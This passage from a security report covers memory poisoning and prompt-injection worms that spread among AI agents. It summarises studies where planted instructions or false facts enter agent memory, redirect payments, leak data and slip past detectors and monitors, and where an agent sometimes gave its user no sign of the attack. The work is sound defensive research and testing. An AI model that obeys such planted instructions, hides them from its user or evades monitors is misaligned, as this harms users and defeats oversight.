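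*Share-Borne AI Virus* summarises several demonstrations of the direct route. In Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024), an instruction spread from model to model inside a connected system. *AgentWorm* (2026) used group messages and changes to configuration files. In *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026), ideas and harmful actions spread through teams of coding agents. Cohen and colleagues (2025) studied email assistants, which combine features of both routes. A message delivers the text, and the recipient's software indexes it for use in later replies.

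There are also signs of the problem outside such studies. According to the same paper, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that while it was training its models against attacks, injections emerged that could copy themselves into emails, files and Slack messages. OpenAI observed no effect beyond simulated tools. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, Riegler and Gautam found 506 posts with injections aimed at AI readers within 72 hours. The posts show that people attempt such attacks, but the number alone isn't evidence that any agent passed one on.

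In the results above for *MemHarmBench*, *Zombie Agents*, *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the quiz questions and the emails, the instructions came from files, web pages, emails or a collaborator's request, not from an authenticated A2A peer. We therefore can't infer from these percentages how often the expense assistant would save a rule from the travel firm's agent.

Authentication would probably not have stopped the instruction from spreading in the file simulations, because the later poisoned files came from colleagues' own assistants, which would have passed the check. It would have excluded files from strangers and made it easier to trace which assistant passed on the instruction. Preventing the next assistant from saving the instruction requires controls on its memory.

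### Measured defences

General defences against prompt injection performed poorly on the emails that Zhang and colleagues generated. A detector that inspected each email missed 91.59% of the attacks. A model trained to ignore instructions in outside content still saved a false memory in 49.07% of cases. A monitor that reviewed the agent's full activity missed 93.46% of attacks on OpenClaw and 40.38% on Claude Code's developer kit. Controls aimed at memory had more varied results.

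| Control | Measured effect | Cost or remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remind the model to get approval before saving outside rules (Huang and colleagues) | Saves from PDFs and images fell from 50–83% to 0–7%, but saves from plain text only from 97–100% to 67–84% | No real help once a rule is in memory |
| Ask the agent to report what it did (Zhang and colleagues) | Attacks that met all three conditions fell to 1.8–23.2% | Agents still saved the false memory in 34–95% of cases |
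| Save condensed lessons instead of the full history (*Zombie Agents*) | Attack success fell from about 77% to 3–15% | Loses detail, and some harmful rules survive |
| Screen memory for any instruction (*Share-Borne AI Virus*) | Flagged all 104 poisoned memories in the main test | Flagged all 24 memories with harmless instructions |
| Screen memory for instructions from anyone but the user (*Share-Borne AI Virus*) | Flagged the same 104 | Flagged 4 of the 24 harmless ones |

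Each row comes from a different set of attacks, so the percentages don't rank the controls against one another.

### Keeping peer content out of memory

The strictest rule bars an agent from saving anything automatically while working with text from a peer. Code can enforce this by removing the memory-writing tool from every model call whose context contains such text. It can identify those calls using the same labels that track untrusted text in the prompt. The rule then holds even if the model treats the hotel's note as true.

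The block has to cover every place the agent later loads text from. OpenClaw, for example, keeps separate files for the user's profile, standing instructions, long-term memory and daily notes. An automatic summary at the end of a session can also carry the hotel's words into memory. If the block covers only the main memory file, the instruction can return through one of the others.

Under this rule, the agent loses some useful knowledge. The expense assistant wouldn't remember, for example, that a certain hotel sends invoices only on request. It can still keep the facts of each claim without storing the peer's free text in memory. Ordinary code can save the hotel, dates and amount in the claims database, and a later session can look them up by claim number.

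### Asking the user before saving

User approval keeps more of the useful knowledge. But in Huang and colleagues' test, the approval step was only a reminder in the prompt, placed before and after the user's request. The reminder worked well against attacks in PDFs and images but failed to stop most plain-text attacks. Once a rule was in memory, a similar reminder to confirm risky actions left the leak rate at 96.7% on both agents.

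Code can make approval dependable by holding each proposed memory in a queue that the model can't bypass. The employee should see the exact sentence and the peer agent that supplied it. If she is asked only whether to adopt the travel firm's guidelines, she could accept a bad rule along with twenty harmless ones.

Scheduled work is harder because nobody is present to answer. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the attack succeeded more often for all six models during scheduled checks than during checks a user had requested. A queue can hold the memories from scheduled checks until the employee returns. Meanwhile, the assistant can continue the task but can't use the new memories in another session.

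None of these tests measured how many approvals people would face in a normal week. As with confirmations of actions, the company can keep the number down. It can ask for approval only of notes that would change how the assistant works.

Asking the agent to report its actions takes less effort than asking for approval, but it only helps after the memory has been saved. It also relies on the agent's own account, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no sign of the attack in 25.0% of cases even when the user had asked what it checked and did. A list of memory changes generated by code would not depend on the agent's account, although the user would still have to read it.

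### Storing facts but not rules

A company could let its assistant remember that a room cost €412 but not an instruction to pay a hotel's claims in a particular way. Results in *Zombie Agents* give this idea some support. Attacks worked best when the agent kept its raw history and much worse when it saved only reflections or lessons, apparently because condensing the text removed many of the planted instructions. The researchers don't consider condensing an adequate defence, since a harmful command can survive as a learned lesson.

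Banning every rule would also remove the ones users want. The screening test in *Share-Borne AI Virus* included reminders, formatting preferences and a user's instruction to confirm the total before ordering, and a general search for instructions flagged them all. When the researchers searched only for instructions that seemed to come from somebody other than the user, all the users' own rules passed, and the four remaining false alarms were mostly checklists for handling data.

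False facts are the larger gap. A false record such as "The reimbursement account ends in 4417" contains no instruction, but it can redirect a payment as effectively as an instruction can. The general screen flagged only one of five false beliefs stored without an instruction. Wang and Mannby's agents had the same weakness, resisting hidden orders but accepting false records.

Removing stored instructions can still slow an attack's spread between agents, because the attack in the file simulations needed a stored instruction to pass itself on. A false fact spreads only when an assistant has an ordinary reason to repeat it. For a single payment, however, requiring account numbers to come from payroll protects the company better.

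### Recording where a memory came from

A source label would record the sender, which the memory update leaves out. Each entry could contain the text, the peer that delivered it, the author if known, the session and the date. The company's code, rather than the model, should fill in these fields from the login and the message, because a model that has accepted the hotel's note might attribute it to the employee.

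An entry in the expense assistant's memory might record that a sentence about a hotel's invoices came from the travel firm's agent and that its author is unknown. The label could allow the assistant to use the sentence to find an invoice but not to choose a payee. A note merged from several others should take the lowest trust level among them, as a summary does.

Code also has to check the label before an agent acts, because a model that interprets such information itself may act despite a mismatch. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing only the field in a planted file that named the record to which a rule applied. When the field didn't match the agent's target record, agents saved the rule 20 percentage points less often. When they did save it, they still followed it in 62.50% of cases with GPT-5 and 66.67% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

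When screening for text from outside sources, the classifier had no record of the sender and judged the source from the wording alone, so an attacker who writes like the user is more likely to pass. A recorded label avoids that guess, unless the peer has already reworded the author's text.

### Letting memories expire

Planted rules don't fade quickly by themselves. When Wang and colleagues tested Claude Code with GPT-5, agents made the attacker's choice in 35% of 120 cases with no unrelated sessions in between, 32.5% after two and 30% after four. In Huang and colleagues' calendar test, Claude Code's leak rate was 96.7% at first and 93.3% after five harmless tasks. Leak rates fell further for some other combinations of agent and test. OpenClaw's email leak rate, for example, fell from 36.7% to 10.0%. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, affected assistants showed no measurable loss of the instruction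 over 15 time steps.

An expiry date would limit how long this can last. If the company deletes notes derived from peers after 30 days, a rule that entered memory in March can't affect a claim in May. The rule can still affect any claim until the company deletes it, so expiry doesn't prevent the first bad payment.

The date has to survive rewriting. When an agent combines old notes into a new one, the new note should expire no later than any of its sources:

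expiry(new note) ≤ min(expiry₁, expiry₂, …, expiryₙ)

Without this rule, an agent that tidies its memory every week would renew the hotel's instruction each time. The rule doesn't help if the agent rereads the original source. The attack in *Zombie Agents* relied on such rereading. The stored instruction sent the agent back to the attacker's page, and each visit produced a new memory with a new date.

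If every note had a short expiry date, the employee would have to repeat every month that she prefers trains. The company can keep her own stated preferences for longer and give short dates only to notes derived from peers, but it needs source labels to tell them apart.

### Limiting what leaves the agent

Limits on outbound traffic act after an instruction has entered memory. OpenClaw's web tool blocks private and internal addresses by default but allows any public one, so the assistants in the file simulations could reach the attacker's service. A list of approved addresses, or a confirmation before the first upload to a new one, would have stopped them. An assistant with a strict list can't freely research unfamiliar hotels, but the company could give that job to a separate agent with no access to claims.

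Private information can leak even through an approved service. In Huang and colleagues' tests, it left through ordinary email, calendar, document and form tools. Code therefore needs to check the recipient as well as the service, for example by allowing calendar invitations only to people in the company directory or people the employee has named.

The same applies to files that many agents read. The expense assistant could be allowed to write freely in the record of its own claim but required to get approval before editing the office's travel rules. In the larger file simulations, the most active 20% of affected assistants caused 69% of onward infections, and 53% of all affected assistants caused none. Checking the most widely read documents first should therefore prevent more spread than checking the same number chosen at random.

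A control doesn't have to be perfect to stop an outbreak. If each affected assistant passes the attack to R others on average and a control blocks a share b of those transmissions, the attack shrinks when

R × (1 − b) < 1, or b > 1 − 1/R.

For assistants affected early in the large simulations, R averaged 1.66 across the four models, so blocking about 40% of transmissions would have brought it down to about 1. For Kimi-K2.6, which had an R of 2.12, it would have taken about 53%. These are rough figures from three runs per model, and they assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the control.

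Such a control would protect the group better than it would protect any one employee, since an outbreak that stops after two assistants may still have changed two bank accounts. It would also have to cover A2A messages, because the travel firm's agent is on the expense assistant's list of approved addresses, and the assistant can include an instruction from its memory in the next request it sends to that agent. The company can reduce that risk by having code build the request from fixed fields, such as the booking number and the dates, with no free text from memory.

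## Testing a deployment and removing instructions that got in

Even if a company's design includes all these controls, one of them may not run. For example, a developer may have forgotten to apply the memory block to the job that writes session summaries. Tests can reveal such faults before an attacker finds them. If an instruction gets in anyway, the company has to remove it and everything its agents derived from it.

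### Four tests, in order

The company should test a copy of its system, with invented data, no live payment service and its own stand-in for the travel firm's agent. Any instruction planted in a test should include a made-up account number that appears nowhere else, so that ordinary code can search for it afterwards.

| Test | What to record | Result that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A valid peer asks for a forbidden change of payee | The caller's identity from the login, the tool call the model proposed, and the rule that decided it | Code refuses the change, and a permitted request from the same peer still works |
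| 2. An honest peer returns a booking whose notes contain a stranger's text | The label on the notes at each step, the finished claim, all outgoing messages and all changes to memory | The planted account reaches no claim, no other agent and no stored rule |
| 3. A second client sends the first client's context identifier | The server's reply, the history it loaded, and the first client's history before and after | The second client learns nothing and adds nothing |
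| 4. A new session begins after the source of a stored rule is gone | Memory before and after the first session, all inputs to the second, and the final decision | The claim uses the account from payroll |

In the first test, the model may decline the request without proposing a tool call. The check outside the model then never runs, so the test provides no evidence that the check works. Testers should therefore also submit the forbidden call directly to the check. They need to test the permitted request too, because otherwise a system that refuses everything would pass.

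The second test needs one version with an instruction in the notes and another with a false fact, because Wang and Mannby's agents resisted the instruction but accepted the false fact. In a third version, the stand-in should reword the notes as its own message, so that they no longer appear to come from a hotel.

In the third test, the server should return the same error for a real identifier as for an invented one. The second client should also try to list the conversation's tasks, because version 1.0 of A2A added an operation that, as Ghumare shows, can filter tasks by context identifier. The test is then worth repeating with two employees who use the same assistant. The A2A project publishes an integration testing kit, but a server can follow every rule in the specification and still admit the second client.

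The fourth test uses the two-session design of *MemHarmBench*, except that the user should ask only for the total of a bill, without telling the agent to adopt any rules. Before the second session, code should check that the planted account number does not appear in the new task or its files.

Testers should run the second session even if they find nothing in memory. In their experiment with web pages, Wang and colleagues found six cases in each set of 240 attacks where the agent made the attacker's choice even though the memory check had found no complete rule. The check may have missed something, or the influence may have survived elsewhere. Testers also need a control run with harmless material, because an agent sometimes makes the attacker's choice without any attack.

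### Why a finished task is weak evidence

An agent can do what an attacker wants and still complete the rest of its task correctly. Wang and colleagues found this most often in attacks on protected settings in maintenance plans. In 83.42% of the attempts with a stored rule, averaged over four combinations of agent and model, the agent used the attacker's setting, finished the plan and showed no anomaly. Some of these plans included steps for validation and approval.

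Monitoring for strange behaviour would give an uneven picture of the danger. Attacks through outside content produced 101 runs with an anomaly. In 36 of them, the attacker's goal was to disrupt operations or waste resources, one of the twelve attacker goals. Agents adopted that goal in only 35.43% of attempts with a stored rule, much less often than most of the others. The result of the fourth test therefore depends only on the account number.

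### How many runs are enough

If an agent fails with probability p on each independent run, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 runs without a failure, the bound is 2.95%, so the result is compatible with a system that fails once in every 34 runs. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 runs without a failure.

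The fourth test has two stages, and the bound depends on how many runs reached the second. Suppose the rule entered memory in 20 of 100 runs and no claim changed. For the whole sequence, the company has no failures in 100 runs and a bound of about 3%. For adoption after retention, it has no failures in 20 runs:

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 13.9%

The other 80 runs don't show what the agent does with a stored rule, which matters when the company changes its model or memory software. If the new version stored the rule in 80% of runs, up to 0.8 × 13.9%, or about 11%, of claims under attack could go wrong without contradicting the earlier result on adoption.

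A bound of 3% on the second stage requires 99 runs in which the agent stored the rule. If the agent retains the rule in 20% of runs, this would take about 500 full runs. Testers can save time by writing the rule into memory themselves. But they should use wording the agent produced in earlier runs, since an agent may treat its own paraphrase differently from the original.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent. A hundred runs made up of ten cases repeated ten times may contain much less information. If every repetition of a case gives the same result, the company has only ten observations and a bound of 26%. Wang and colleagues caution that their intervals do not account for this dependence. For each combination of agent and model, the number of cases that left the rule in memory was the same in all three repetitions, for example 160 of 192 for OpenClaw with GPT-5. This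 suggests that the outcome depended a lot on the case, so a company learns more from new cases than from extra repetitions.

### Attackers who adapt

Even a large fixed test measures only the attacks that someone put in it. An attacker can try something, look at the result and try something else. If an attack has a 3% chance of success each time, which 100 clean runs cannot rule out, then the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

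1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 95%.

An attacker who learns from failures can become more likely to succeed with each attempt, so testing with a fixed set of attacks can be misleading. In the email tests by Zhang and colleagues, two of the agents would have had a perfect score if they had been tested only with the simple handwritten emails, but emails from a trained model often deceived them.

The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises submissions to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), some of which cite adaptive attacks that got past defences more than 90% of the time. That figure describes particular attacks and defences, so it doesn't predict the result for the expense assistant, but it is a good reason not to rely on the model to refuse.

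Fixed tests are still useful for detecting whether an update has broken something. The company can also give testers a budget and let them revise their attacks after seeing each result. The report should state how many attempts the testers made and what they knew about the system, because a result of "no success" means little without those details.

### What revocation leaves behind

Suppose the company discovers on 2 April that its assistant stored the hotel's account number on 4 March. The company can revoke the travel firm's credential and stop its assistant from contacting the firm. This blocks new messages, but the old text remains in the saved conversation, the assistant's memory and any file the assistant wrote.

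Revoking a client's access may not end its current exchange. An A2A client can follow a task over a stream, a connection that the server keeps open to send updates. *A2ABreak* found that a server that follows all the rules may keep sending updates after the client has lost its access. The paper lists this gap but gives no worked attack. The gap probably exists because the server checks the credential when the client opens the stream and no rule requires it to check again.

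If the travel firm revoked another company's access, it would also need to close that company's open streams and delete any addresses that company had registered for notifications. A simple test is to revoke a client's access in the middle of a long task and record when the last update reaches the client.

### Cleaning up

**1. The company stops the peer.** It revokes the credential, closes open connections and cancels unfinished tasks. It also pauses the assistant's scheduled jobs and writes to memory, which could otherwise make new copies of the instructions during the clean-up. Before deleting anything, the company saves a protected copy of the memory and logs for the investigation. The travel firm may be honest, and if so, the pause can end once the firm has removed the hotel's text.

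**2. Find what derives from its text.** The search starts with everything that came from the peer and repeatedly adds whatever the agents made from it:

D₀ = texts received from the peer

Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ plus every text that has a source in Dₖ

The search ends when a round adds no new texts. In this case, the booking record may lead to a memory note, the note to a weekly summary, and the summary to a claim and a line in the office travel rules. As with trust labels, the search will include some harmless texts.

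Listing A2A tasks by context identifier helps to find the work done in one conversation. Ghumare notes that before version 1.0, a client that lost its task identifiers also lost the work. The list doesn't cover memory, and it omits tasks passed to an agent that uses a different identifier. If the company kept no record of sources, it can search for the account number and similar wording, but this will miss paraphrases. It is then safer to suspect everything the assistant wrote after 4 March.

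**3. Restore or delete memory.** The company can restore a copy from before 4 March or delete only the affected entries. Suppose the assistant has saved 60 notes since then, nine of which derive from the booking record. Restoring the old copy removes all nine but also loses the other 51. Deleting only the nine keeps the rest, but any affected note that the source records missed stays in memory. As a compromise, the company can restore the old copy and add back only notes whose sources are known and clean.

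The hospital tests by Yang and colleagues showed that saved code needs the same treatment as saved text. Studies have measured how many poisoned memories a screen can flag, but a company needs to know how well its agent works after a repair. According to Lotfi and colleagues, there is no robust way yet to verify that an agent's long-term memory remains authentic and unaltered.

Restoring memory doesn't reverse a payment, so the company has to review every claim in the list from step 2 and correct any wrong transfer through its bank. Hansen, a reporter at MeriTalk, writes that the US government asked, in a request for information, about rollback mechanisms for agents whose actions cause lasting changes outside their own systems.

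**4. Warning the operators of downstream agents.** Another agent may have saved the instruction before the company found it. The company should contact that agent's operator and provide the message identifiers, the dates and the type of change to look for. Sending the full malicious text to the agent itself could plant the instruction again. A2A has no standard way to make a recipient delete a message, so the company may have to rely on the operator to confirm the deletion.

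**5. Retest in a fresh session.** Testers repeat the task that went wrong, using the repaired memory and no earlier conversation. If the instruction changed 60% of claims before the repair and was still fully active, the chance of five independent runs all coming out clean would be 0.4⁵, or about 1%. A weakened remnant of the instruction could still go undetected, so five clean runs are useful only as a first check.

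Waiting for the instruction to fade is a poor substitute for the other steps. When Wang and colleagues put four unrelated sessions between the attack and the test, nine cases per model stopped producing the attacker's choice, but three previously clean cases started producing it. The retest should also let the assistant reread its usual sources, because a page or booking that still contains the instruction can put it back into memory.

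### What the logs need to contain

An investigator can follow an instruction only if the company recorded the links while its agents were working.

| Log field | What it allows an investigator to do |
|---|---|
| Time, authenticated caller and user, if verified | Find who sent a message and for whom |
| Message, task, context and session identifiers | Connect the A2A exchange with the agent's own session |
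| Source and fingerprint of each incoming text | Find exact copies |
| Sources of each memory entry, summary and file | Find everything derived from a text |
| Version of the memory and model in each session | Choose a clean copy and repeat the test |
| Tool call, its values and the rule that allowed it | Find actions to reverse |
| Recipient of each outgoing message or file | Decide whom to warn |

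Code, not the agent, should write these entries, and it should put them where the agent can't edit them.

Lotfi and colleagues observe that agent identifiers and activity logs are neither standardised nor mandatory, and that they cost money and reduce privacy. The travel firm may therefore keep no record that matches the company's. Full logs would also contain itineraries, card payments and perhaps medical reasons for a trip, and would keep them after the company had deleted the originals. Logs can also expose credentials. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese account of a NIST post from August 2026, mentions credentials left in logs as plain text.

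The company can reduce the exposure by logging a fingerprint in place of the text, although a fingerprint won't match a paraphrase. An ordinary fingerprint also gives little protection to short values. A ten-digit account number has only 10¹⁰ possibilities, and a computer that tests a billion a second would try them all in ten seconds. Computing the fingerprint with a secret key prevents this as long as the company keeps the key away from the logs.

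Deleting logs early protects privacy but can make clean-up impossible. If a note can stay in memory for 90 days but the company deletes its logs after 30, an investigator may find the note but not its source. The company could delete full message texts after a few weeks and keep the identifiers and source links until every memory that depends on them has been deleted.

### OWASP and NIST guidance

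In December 2025, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, published a list for agents. It includes memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, and cascading failures, in which a false signal spreads through automated systems (OWASP, 2025). The security company Aikido summarises the measures against memory poisoning as separating memories, filtering text before storage, tracking its origin and letting suspicious entries expire. A company can use the OWASP list to check that its test plan covers the main risks, but it still has to choose its own test cases and pass marks.

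NIST has concentrated on identity and access. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes the ten principles in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal access that is temporary and revocable. There should also be a tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter. Following these principles would make steps 1 and 2 of a clean-up much easier, but they don't include a procedure for repairing memory. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

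Respondents in Riggs, Hamin and colleagues' *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (2026) widely agreed that established security practices still apply but need adapting for agents. More detailed advice is due from NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI, which US agencies now have to call "super intelligence". As of 20 October 2026, the project listed multi-agent systems as a proposed use case, but its downloadable outline covered predictive AI.
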